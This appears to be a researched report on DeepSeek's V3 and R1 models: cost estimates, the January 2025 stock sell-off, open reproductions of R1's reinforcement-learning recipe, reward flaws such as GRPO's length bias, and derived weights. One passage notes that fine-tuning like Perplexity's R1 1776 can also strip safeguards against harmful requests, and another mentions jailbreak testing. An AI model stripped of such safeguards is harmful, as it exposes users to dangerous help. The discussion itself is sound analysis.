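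Comparisons with American models made the saving look larger than it was. Taboga cites Stanford estimates of 79 million dollars for training GPT-4, 192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, so Meta's model appears to have cost 30 times as much as V3. But Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* reports that Meta's model took 30.8 million GPU hours, nearly twelve times the 2.6 million V3 took for the same stage. Most of the remaining difference comes from the price of a GPU hour, which was about 5.50 dollars in the Stanford estimate and 2 dollars in DeepSeek's. A twelvefold saving in chip time is still large, but investors who compared the dollar figures were partly comparing two accounting methods.

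Estimates of DeepSeek's wider spending were already circulating before R1 came out. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, estimated in its post on V3 that preliminary experiments had used two to four times the computation of the final training run, which would add 11 to 22 million dollars at DeepSeek's rental price. The post also counted 139 technical authors on the V3 paper and put the cost of running DeepSeek for a year at closer to 500 million dollars, with wide error bars because its author knew little about business costs in China.

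On 31 January, SemiAnalysis published a higher estimate of DeepSeek's spending, at about 1.6 billion dollars on servers plus 944 million to operate them. Patel and colleagues compared treating the 6 million dollar figure as the total to mistaking the cost of one part for the cost of a whole product. They also believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which it shared with the hedge fund High-Flyer. Alexandr Wang had given the same number, but Patel and colleagues counted only about 10,000 of the chips as H100s, the type that US rules had barred from China. They counted about 10,000 more as H800s, which have the same computing power as H100s but slower connections between chips.

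These are an outside firm's estimates, and DeepSeek has not published accounts that would confirm them. Patel and colleagues were probably wrong to suggest that DeepSeek had left R1's computing use out of its paper because the figure would reveal more chips than it had implied. They expected creating the training data to be a large part of the total, but the total DeepSeek later published was small, with 5,000 GPU hours for the data. It left out experiments and failed attempts, so it does not settle how many chips the company had.

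The figures measure different things. A company with a tested recipe, skilled staff and enough chips could perhaps repeat V3's final run for about 6 million dollars. A company starting with none of these would have to spend hundreds of millions. The planned budgets of American companies covered research, failed runs and serving customers as well as final runs, so the 6 million dollars was a poor guide to whether those budgets were too high.

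### Amodei's cost curve

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepted DeepSeek's figure but argued that it should not have surprised anyone. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he wrote that better designs, more efficient use of chips and better hardware had for years been reducing the cost of training a model of given quality. He guessed that this cost was falling about fourfold a year.

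Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" and had been trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay. On the trend, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet by about a factor of 2 on the scaling curve, so a model as weak as V3 would have cost half as much as Sonnet even before that saving. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives an expected cost about 8 times lower than Sonnet's. If Sonnet cost 30 million dollars, V3 was a little over 5 times cheaper, which is "on-trend at best". In Amodei's view, the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

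The argument depends on the fourfold rate, which Amodei offers as a guess. In a 2020 paper, his team measured a rate of about 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms alone. At that rate the expected saving would be only about 3.4-fold, and V3 would be ahead of the trend. The older figure leaves out hardware and engineering efficiency, and Amodei thought progress had sped up since, so the true rate was probably higher. Patel and colleagues also give a rate of fourfold a year for algorithms.

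The choice of American model matters as much. Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, five months before V3. A fourfold yearly fall amounts to a factor of about 1.8 over five months, but Meta's model needed nearly twelve times as much chip time as V3 and performed worse, so DeepSeek was far ahead of the trend by this comparison. Either DeepSeek had made an unusual advance or Meta had been inefficient, and Interconnects reported that V3's numbers "made Meta look wasteful". An investor who took Meta's published figures as typical of American companies would have overestimated V3's significance. Amodei's rough figure for Sonnet would have corrected this, but his essay came out after share prices fell.

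Amodei also had reasons to play down the saving. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and his essay argues for strict American controls on chip exports, a case that would look weaker if a Chinese company had made those chips unnecessary. Even so, he called V3 "the real innovation" and credited DeepSeek with impressive engineering. By his numbers, V3's cost was compatible with steady progress among the leading companies, but the numbers are too rough to establish that it was an ordinary result.

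### Whether cheaper AI means fewer chips

Even if investors had been right about the cost, companies would not necessarily have bought fewer chips, because a fall in price usually increases use. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption by making steam power worth using in more places. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and within days it became the standard reply to the sell-off. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the prospect of AI becoming a commodity "we just can't get enough of", according to Sherwood News.

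Whether the paradox applies depends on how strongly use responds to price. If a new method cuts the chip time per token by a factor of *k*, and people respond by using *k*^ε times as many tokens, the total demand for chips changes by a factor of

*k* × *k*^ε / *k*² = *k*^(ε − 1)

where ε is the price elasticity of demand and prices fall in line with costs. With a tenfold saving and an ε of 1.3, use grows 20-fold and the demand for chips doubles. With an ε of 0.7, use grows only fivefold and the demand for chips halves. The investors who sold Nvidia were in effect betting that ε was below 1, and nobody had a reliable estimate of it in January 2025.

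Amodei made a related argument about training. A company that finds a way to train the same model for half the money can save the difference or train a better model for the original sum. He wrote that companies nearly always train the better model, because it is worth so much more to them. Efficiency gains would then improve models while training budgets stayed the same or rose. He found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

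R1 was also a reason to expect more demand for chips. It was cheap per token, but it wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning for a problem that an ordinary model would answer in a few hundred. If people switched to reasoning models, each question would take more computation.

Demand has clearly risen since then. Nvidia's revenue rose 86 per cent, from 44 billion dollars in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to 82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which run the largest American data centres, together spent about 410 billion dollars on capital investment in 2025 and planned about 725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Brian Colello, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told CNBC in early 2026 that he had seen no slowdown in AI spending during 2025 and expected spending to accelerate.

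Use grew much faster than spending. Taboga gives estimates from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four leading US laboratories (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

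The American laboratories lost share in the first half of 2026, but their traffic was still nearly forty times as high as in January 2025. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) estimate in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that OpenRouter handles only about 2 per cent of the world's AI tokens, and warn that it probably over-represents developers and other sophisticated users. Its customers can switch models easily, so its market shares may not hold elsewhere.

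Taboga calls this "Jevons paradox in practice". The investors' forecast was wrong, since demand for chips did not fall over the following year and a half. The figures are weaker evidence that low prices caused the growth, because models also became more capable and companies began to use them for long tasks that take many steps. Patel and colleagues reported at the end of January, within days of the share-price fall, that DeepSeek's models had already pushed up the price of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. But they thought people were overusing the Jevons paradox, and called it only "closer to reality" than the claim that the world had too many chips.

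### Whether the fall was a mistake

Share prices recovered before the evidence on demand came in. The Nasdaq 100 made up its losses within days, according to Sherwood News. Nvidia's shares took longer, and Siegler writes in *DeepSought* that they had largely bounced back after a couple of weeks but stayed depressed until the summer. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the reaction "a massive overreaction in the West".

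The later rise does not prove this. A share price reflects the chances of several outcomes, so a sensible investor can sell because of a risk of something that never happens. Suppose investors had at first seen no chance that cheap training would halve Nvidia's value, and then came to think the chance was one in three. The shares should then fall by a third of 50 per cent, or about 17 per cent. If the danger passed, the shares would recover, but the fall would still have been reasonable.

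A better argument that the reaction was too large is that the danger should have looked smaller at the time. Investors could already read in V3's report that the stated cost excluded research. Confino (2025) reported in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* that many on Wall Street called the sell-off overdone the next day, though people who advise clients to hold technology shares would be likely to say that. The Nasdaq 100's recovery within days also suggests that some buyers quickly reached the same view, but it is hard to conclude more from prices alone.

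### Why prices moved a week late

V3's cost became public on 26 December, and R1 and its price list followed on 20 January. American exchanges were closed that day for a public holiday, then traded for four days before Nvidia fell by 17 per cent on Monday 27 January. In Taboga's account, prices moved only after the first data on the app's adoption and outside analyses of the model had circulated. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, by contrast, shares reacted almost at once.

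Part of the delay may be due to the time it takes to digest technical news. DeepSeek published the V3 report the day after Christmas, "while most of the Western AI world was off", as Interconnects put it. V3 was also an ordinary model, while most of the excitement in January was about R1, a reasoning model. To conclude that someone had matched o1 for 6 million dollars, an investor had to know that DeepSeek had built R1 on V3 and then find the cost in V3's report. The New York Times article that appeared in The Star on Friday 24 January brought V3's cost to general readers.

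However, this explanation does not easily account for the investors who are paid to read such reports. SemiAnalysis sells research to the finance industry and had been writing about DeepSeek for months. Patel and colleagues said that to close watchers the news was "not exactly 'new'". R1's API price was published in dollars on the day of release, and readers needed no technical knowledge to see that it was about a twenty-seventh of o1's. Some professional investors must have known most of the relevant facts by 21 January. They either did not think the facts were important or did not expect others to act on them.

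Some reports point to the app's rise to first place in the App Store as the trigger. The timing fits, since the app most likely reached first place late on Sunday evening in the United States. By 1:20 a.m. on Monday in New York, Fortune's *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (2025) was already reporting falls in technology shares around the world. Anyone could check the ranking without reading a paper, and it was striking that a Chinese app had overtaken ChatGPT.

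But the ranking contained almost no information about the cost of training. A popular chatbot needs chips to answer its users, so its success was, if anything, good news for Nvidia. Fortune attributed the fall to talk that had grown over the weekend about the model's low cost and less advanced chips. That talk probably also drove people to download the app, in which case it caused both the ranking and the sell-off. The ranking may still have added to the selling by convincing people that DeepSeek was real and important, even if they could not judge the technical claims.

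Investors were also reacting to one another. A fund manager who thought the cost story exaggerated still had a reason to sell on Monday morning if she expected others to sell, because the price would be lower by the afternoon. Such selling requires news that investors have seen and know others have seen. Unlike a month-old table in a technical report, a weekend of posts by well-known investors, newspaper stories and a chart could meet that condition. Because the exchanges were closed, investors could not trade on the talk as it spread, and they reacted to three days of it in one session. The Japanese dealer's remark about clients who wanted an excuse to take profits fits this account, as does the quick recovery of the Nasdaq 100.

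Chipmakers and utilities fell while Meta and Amazon rose, as one would expect if sellers had thought through who would lose from lower spending on chips. This counts against blind panic but does not rule out herding, because people can copy one another's trades even when the reasoning behind those trades is sensible.

V3 probably caused no alarm in December because investors were slow to read about it, and the fall probably came all at once because of herding. The app was most likely a visible sign that helped turn slow recognition into sudden selling. Comparing trading records from the night of 26 January with the times of posts and App Store chart changes could test this order of events. Whichever explanation is right, the central claims about cost and quality that investors acted on were at least a week old when they sold.

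## Reproductions and derived models, from late January 2025

By the time Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January, two university groups had published small-scale versions of R1's training. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, released its code by 24 January, and one in Hong Kong posted results on 25 January. Some newspapers treated such projects as copies of R1. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported the Berkeley researchers' claim to have replicated R1 for under $30. Their model had 3 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, and had learned to solve simple arithmetic puzzles.

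People used the word "reproduction" for four kinds of work. Some groups repeated DeepSeek's RL recipe on a much smaller model, with the first results published within four days of R1's release. Others trained small models on R1's reasoning traces and said they had matched DeepSeek's distilled models by 10 February. The search company Perplexity modified R1's published weights the same month. The fourth kind, rebuilding R1 from scratch, would also require training a base model of V3's size, which none of the projects described here attempted.

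### TinyZero's number puzzle

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the Berkeley project, used the game Countdown, in which a player combines a few given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game suits RL because a program can generate any number of puzzles and check any solution. Success depends more on searching than on knowing mathematics.

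The software company Oumi publishes a lightly modified copy of the scoring code. The program extracts the expression between two answer markers in the last line of the model's output. If there is none, the reward is 0. Otherwise the program checks that the expression uses each given number exactly once and equals the target. A correct expression earns 1. A readable but wrong one earns a small format score, which is 0.1 in the version described in *getting cot to emerge on toy tasks* (2026), a blog post whose author reused TinyZero's code.

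The format score of 0.1 gives a weak model something to learn from before it has solved any puzzles, but it is the same for a careless guess as for a near miss. A model that guesses and is right 5 per cent of the time averages 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, while one that tries several combinations and is right 60 per cent of the time averages 0.64. Apart from format, the reward depends only on the answer, so if the model starts to search and check its work, it does so because that raises its score.

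Pan and colleagues reported that their 3-billion-parameter model, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, developed self-checking and search "all on its own". Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied the change more closely in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, using TinyZero's code to train Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B for 250 steps each, with four attempts at every puzzle. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60 per cent, compared with 30 for Llama.

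At first Qwen wrote out its checks in words, for example that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high". Later in training it dropped the commentary and tried one combination after another until it found one that worked. Training had preserved only the search, which was the part that earned reward. R1-Zero's reasoning had also been hard to read.

The result depended on model size. The smallest version, with 0.5 billion parameters, failed to learn. Jiayi Pan, the doctoral student who led the project, wrote on X that it guessed once and stopped, while models with at least 1.5 billion parameters learned to search and revise. DeepSeek's first attempts, on the much harder AIME problems, had failed even with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. The size a model needs therefore depends on the task, probably because RL can only reinforce successes the model already achieves occasionally.

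### Larger repetitions of the RL recipe

At the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied RL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba base model trained on a great deal of mathematics. Their project, SimpleRL, used only 8,000 problems from the MATH collection and their final answers. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent, or from 5 to 10 of the 30 problems. RL also raised its average over five mathematics tests from 30.2 to 48.8 per cent, while supervised training on the same 8,000 examples lowered it to 26.5. Alibaba's own chat version of the model, trained with 2.5 million supervised examples, averaged 43.8.

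Zeng and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm than the one used to train R1, and had completed many of their experiments before R1 came out. They wrote that they had arrived at a similar approach independently.

Reproductions on bigger models followed. In February the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University released Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used PPO and about 57,000 problems to bring Qwen2.5-32B to 48.1 per cent on AIME 2024. In March a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua reached 50 per cent with the same base model and DAPO, a modified version of GRPO. DeepSeek had reported 47.0 per cent when it applied its R1-Zero method to this model, so both groups had matched DeepSeek's result on a model they could afford to train.

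The DAPO team's ordinary GRPO run stopped at about 30 per cent. The team gained the other 20 points by letting the probability of a good answer rise further in one update, discarding questions that the model always or never answered correctly, giving every token equal weight and lowering the reward for overlong answers. DeepSeek had mentioned its own looser clipping limit but had not published its RL software. Others could get the method working from DeepSeek's paper, but they had to rediscover some of the details that made it work well.

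### Training on R1's traces

*Open R1* was the most ambitious of the public projects. Hugging Face, which runs the website where most developers publish open weights, set out to build the parts that DeepSeek had kept private. It planned to recreate the distilled models, then recreate the RL that produced R1-Zero, and finally take a base model through the whole multi-stage training.

Only the first step produced a finished result. On 10 February Hugging Face released 220,000 mathematical traces generated with R1 and reported that models trained on them matched DeepSeek's distilled models. On 11 March it released 100,000 solutions to 10,000 competitive programming problems. According to Hugging Face, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these solutions outperformed R1 itself on a new set of problems from the 2024 informatics olympiad. A distilled model can outperform the model that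 generated its training data when it trains only on the skill being tested.

On 26 May Hugging Face declared the first step complete with 350,000 traces in mathematics, programming and science, which it had checked for correctness. If these traces were as long as R1's average solution to a contest problem, buying them at R1's launch price would have cost about 6,700 dollars. Hugging Face trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them, and the table compares the result with the model DeepSeek had distilled from the same base.

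| Test | Hugging Face's model | DeepSeek's distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| MATH-500 | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.4% | 37.4% |

Hugging Face describes OpenR1 Distill 7B on its model page as "fully open and reproducible", which DeepSeek's version is not, because DeepSeek withheld most of its training data. In May 2026 the project still listed only its first step as complete.

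Hugging Face also retested DeepSeek's six distilled models. On MATH-500, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, its scores were within about 2.5 points of DeepSeek's. On AIME 2024, four of the six models scored 3 to 7 points lower than DeepSeek had reported, with the largest gap for the 70-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face thought the number of answers sampled per question probably explained the differences, since the test has only 30 problems.

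OpenThoughts, a collaboration between university researchers and the company Bespoke Labs, worked on the same idea at the same time. *动手复现 DeepSeek-R1-Zero 顿悟时刻*, a Chinese guide on ByteDance's cloud platform Volcengine, calls OpenThoughts the most mature of the early reproductions. According to the guide, the project produced datasets of 17,000 and 114,000 examples and came close to DeepSeek's distilled models through supervised training alone. The guide also lists a set of 1.68 million examples distilled from R1.

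Developers also used reasoning traces from other models. In early February, Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published *s1* (2025), for which they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and the model scored 56.7 per cent on AIME 2024. Sky-T1, from another Berkeley group, was trained on traces from Alibaba's QwQ and came out ten days before R1. Distillation of reasoning would therefore have spread without R1. But R1 was a stronger teacher, and DeepSeek's terms permitted distillation, while Google's restricted the use of Gemini's output to build competing models.

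The scores of these projects on the same exam, with their starting points, are as follows.

| Project | Released in 2025 | Base model | Training material | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 25 January | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 problems, RL | 33.3% |
| s1 | early February | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 Gemini traces | 56.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | February | Qwen2.5-32B | 57,000 problems, RL | 48.1% |
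| DAPO | March | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 problems, RL | 50% |
| Open R1 | 26 May | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 R1 traces | 52.7% |

The 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning traces did slightly better than models more than four times its size trained only with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had found the same advantage for distillation in its own tests.

### Whether RL created the "aha moment"

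DeepSeek had presented R1-Zero's habit of interrupting itself to reconsider as something that emerged during RL. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* by running V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had started from, on their own servers. They gave it 500 MATH questions and found that it already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any RL. R1-Zero did so more often, but answers that contained such phrases were not necessarily more accurate.

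*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten base models, with more mixed results. Most of the Qwen2.5 models already checked their work and backtracked before RL, and RL barely changed how often they did so, even as their answers grew longer. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of answers with these behaviours rose from almost none to about half. RL can therefore make a rare behaviour common. It is harder to say whether RL can create a new one, because a small sample would probably miss a behaviour that appears once in ten thousand answers.

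Liu and colleagues also found that the usual way of measuring progress exaggerated it. Researchers normally put each question inside a template with instructions, as DeepSeek did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0 per cent of MATH-500 when given only the question, 50.6 per cent with Alibaba's template and 0 per cent with DeepSeek's. SimpleRL used Alibaba's template and rose from 52.4 to 77.2 per cent on this test, a gain of about 25 points, but the gain over the question-only score is about 8. Much of the apparent improvement came from restoring an ability that the template had suppressed.

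### The length bias in GRPO

Liu and colleagues traced part of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers to a flaw in GRPO. The full formula divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, so a fixed penalty is smaller per token in a longer answer. Many readers had taken the growing length as a sign that the model was learning to think harder.

In the earlier example of 16 answers with 4 correct, every wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Spread over 500 tokens, that is a penalty of about 0.0012 per token. Over 5,000 tokens it is a tenth of that. Correct answers get a larger reward per token when they are short. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers the least, so the model's mistakes tend to grow longer.

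GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. A correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one in the group and 1.73 if four answers are correct. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.94 and 0.75.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was about the same as with GRPO, but answers stopped getting longer once the reward levelled off, and wrong answers were considerably shorter. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, and it scored 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024. The run took 216 GPU hours, compared with 101,376 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) independently reached the same diagnosis, and found that models trained only on correct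 answers produced shorter output than models trained on both correct and wrong ones.

The correction applied to more than GRPO, as Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations they checked, including those of SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Several groups that had reported growing answer length as a successful reproduction of R1-Zero had also reproduced this bias. Answers also got longer under Dr. GRPO, so the bias did not cause all of the growth, but nobody has published a full-size rerun of R1-Zero that would show how much it caused.

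### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, so that a wrong answer was as likely to earn one as a correct one. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were accurate. Random rewards brought little improvement to Meta's Llama and the research model OLMo2, or made them worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5.

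Random rewards should cancel out over many questions, and researchers disagree about why they did not. Shao and colleagues attributed it to clipping, which limits how far an update can raise an answer's probability. Once the probability has passed that limit, a further lucky reward has no effect, but an unlucky one still lowers it. The noise therefore does not average to zero, and they argued that what remains strengthens habits the model already has, in this case writing out solutions in the style of program code.

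Other researchers suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the text of 54.6 per cent of them, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8 per cent. On a benchmark that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends such experiments on the ground that none of its training datasets appears in Alibaba's list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This defence is weak because the list may be incomplete and the evidence of memorisation concerns the test problems, not the training datasets.

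A third explanation is that the starting model is strong enough to benefit from almost any training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports a version of this. In its experiments, OLMo-2 received random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the effect depended on the input's content. On this account, the prompt draws out an ability the model already has, and some random updates happen to make that ability easier to use.

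The studies used different prompts, clipping limits and models, so the question is open. They give little reason to doubt R1, which came close to o1 on AIME 2025, the exam where the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared. But they are a reason to distrust small reproductions that started from Qwen and reported only MATH-500 results.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RL mostly strengthens what a base model can already do, it may add no new abilities at all. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt will solve it at least once with probability

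1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a base model solves each of ten problems one time in ten, its pass@1 is 10 per cent, but with 64 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve all ten. If RL then raises its success rate to 90 per cent on six of the problems and reduces it to zero on the other four, pass@1 rises to 54 per cent while pass@64 drops to 60 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RL beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had many. This held across several model families, RL algorithms and kinds of problem. The base models could already produce the reasoning paths that the trained models used. Distillation, by contrast, could give a model new patterns of reasoning from its teacher.

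Zeng and colleagues had reported the opposite in *SimpleRL-Zoo* a month earlier. Their trained Mistral-Small-24B stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model for every *k* up to 128. The starting points probably explain part of the disagreement, since this model had shown almost no checking behaviour before RL and so had the most to gain. Pass@*k* also inflates base models' scores on the AIME at very large *k*. Answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63 per cent chance of hitting the right one at least once. Guessing would not explain why the reasoning paths overlapped, though.

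A later reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), claims that RL can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, a planned order of problems. This is plausible because under GRPO a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, and a good order could keep giving it problems it sometimes solves. Zeng and colleagues had also found that RL failed when the problems were too hard for the base model.

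The dispute affects when R1's capability became public. If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, V3-Base, which DeepSeek had published in December, could already do much of what R1 could, and anyone could have found some of those abilities by sampling it many times. But R1 is far more useful to someone who asks a question once and cannot tell which of 64 answers is right.

### Derived weights

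A derived model is a version of R1, or of one of its distilled models, whose weights someone else has changed. The best-known example is R1 1776, which Perplexity released on 18 February 2025. R1 refused or evaded questions on subjects that the Chinese authorities censor. Perplexity had people identify about 300 such subjects, collected some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained R1 further to answer them. It published the new weights and reported that the model's reasoning scores had hardly changed. The name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

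To modify R1, Perplexity needed a server that could hold a very large model, but it didn't need its own base model or reasoning data. The technique it used to remove restrictions from R1 can also remove others, including protections against harmful requests, so the people who modify the weights decide which of DeepSeek's choices to keep.

At the end of January Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, counted more than 500 derived models on its site, with 2.5 million downloads combined, about five times as many as the original R1 had. Some of these were compressed copies of the same weights, made to fit on smaller machines, so the count overstates the variety. Still, a week after the release, most downloads of R1 in some form came from someone other than DeepSeek. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) reports that R1 quickly became the most-liked model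 in the site's history.

In November 2025 the American company Deep Cogito based its Cogito v2.1 on DeepSeek-V3, and Hugging Face called the result the leading open-weight model from the United States. THUNLP, the Tsinghua University group behind *JustRL*, still used R1's smallest distilled model as a teacher in an experiment it published in April 2026, fifteen months after the model's release.

### Why nobody can withdraw the weights

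OpenAI can change or retire o1 for all its customers at once because the model runs on its own servers. DeepSeek can do the same with its app and API, but it cannot shut off copies of the published weights that other people have downloaded, because those run without contacting the company.

Deleting R1's files from Hugging Face would stop new downloads only from that page. Anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere, as the MIT licence allows. The licence has no end date and no clause for revoking permission, so people could keep using the old version even if DeepSeek published a later one under stricter terms. Cloud companies that host R1 for customers would have to remove it separately, and a court order in one country would not bind a user in another.

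Derived models make a recall even harder. A modified or compressed R1 has different files and often a different name, so a search for exact copies would miss it. The small models trained on R1's traces have some of its abilities but none of its weights, and removing the original would not affect them.

Publishing weights also limits how well a developer can correct mistakes. In its September 2025 safety report, DeepSeek measured how easily jailbreaks defeat R1, but every copy downloaded by then kept the weakness unless its owner addressed it. Developers who publish weights have to find serious faults before release, because they can't repair every copy afterward as they could with a model offered only through an API.

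### How fast the method spread, and what Qwen2.5 contributed

The first repetition of the RL recipe appeared four days after R1. Hugging Face released its first large set of traces three weeks after R1, and DAPO improved on DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter result after about eight weeks. Researchers also moved quickly to other subjects. *Logic-RL*, inspired by R1, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 logic puzzles and reported that the model learned to reflect on and verify its work, though the puzzles contained no examples of either.

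Almost all of these projects started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had been public since September 2024. Liu and colleagues suggest that one reason is that these models give RL more successes to reinforce. When they gave several base models eight attempts at each problem, the Qwen2.5 models solved more problems than any others, including the far larger V3-Base. Zeng and colleagues applied the same recipe to ten base models, with the following results for five of them, averaged over six mathematics tests.

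| Base model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% | 29.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 61.9% |

The recipe worked on every model, so it did not depend on Qwen. But the trained Llama was still far behind a Qwen model of similar size that had received no RL. If Llama had been the only choice in January 2025, the first reproductions would still have shown a real effect, but few people would have compared the results with o1.

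To learn more about what Llama lacked, Gandhi and colleagues trained it briefly before RL on Countdown examples written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which showed backtracking and other habits of good problem solvers. Llama then improved as much as Qwen during RL. It did equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer, but examples filled with placeholder text of the same length left it at 30 to 35 per cent. Llama had lacked the habits and could learn them from a small dataset. Qwen already had them, perhaps because Alibaba had included a lot of machine-written text in its pre-training.

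Free software also saved time. TinyZero ran on veRL, an RL library that ByteDance had published in 2024, and the MATH problems had been public since 2021. By January, researchers outside the large companies had the models, the code and the problems, and some were already working on the method. The Hong Kong group had finished many of its experiments before R1 came out. DeepSeek showed that a simple recipe worked at full scale and released a strong model whose traces anyone could use. Without that demonstration, groups like the one in Hong Kong would probably have shown the same thing on a small scale weeks or months later. The traces made a larger difference, because OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden and nobody outside the company could have built the same datasets from it.

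## Later releases in 2025 and 2026, and whether the shock repeated

DeepSeek published about a dozen more models and updates between R1's release and the end of 2026. Several were stronger and cheaper than R1, and the main ones had open weights. Most of the later releases drew little reaction, which suggests that a strong, cheap, open model was not enough on its own to cause a shock like that of January 2025. Share prices did fall after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash in September, but this time other Chinese AI developers lost the most.

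### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek designed many of its later models for agents, programs in which a model works on a task over many steps using tools such as a search engine or code editor. The table lists the main releases, with dates from DeepSeek's documentation.

| Date | Release | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | An update of R1 that reasons for longer |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model that answers with or without a reasoning phase |
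| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Reasoning combined with the use of tools |
| 24 April 2026 | V4 preview | Up to 1 million tokens of context |
| 13 August 2026 | V4 Pro, general release | Better results as an agent, peak and off-peak prices |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | Image input, a smaller cache, lower prices |
| 17 October 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Minor update |

None of DeepSeek's later 2025 releases upset American markets. R1-0528 came out on the day Nvidia reported its results for the quarter to April, and Nvidia's shares rose the next day. Shares in Chinese chip designers jumped after DeepSeek remarked that V3.1 used a number format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. According to Interconnected, a newsletter by Kevin Xu, the fanfare over V3.1 came from this unprompted comment and had little to do with the model's performance. DeepSeek (2025) presented V3.2 in December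 as "reasoning-first". According to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), an experimental version released in September ran on Huawei and Cambricon chips from its first day.

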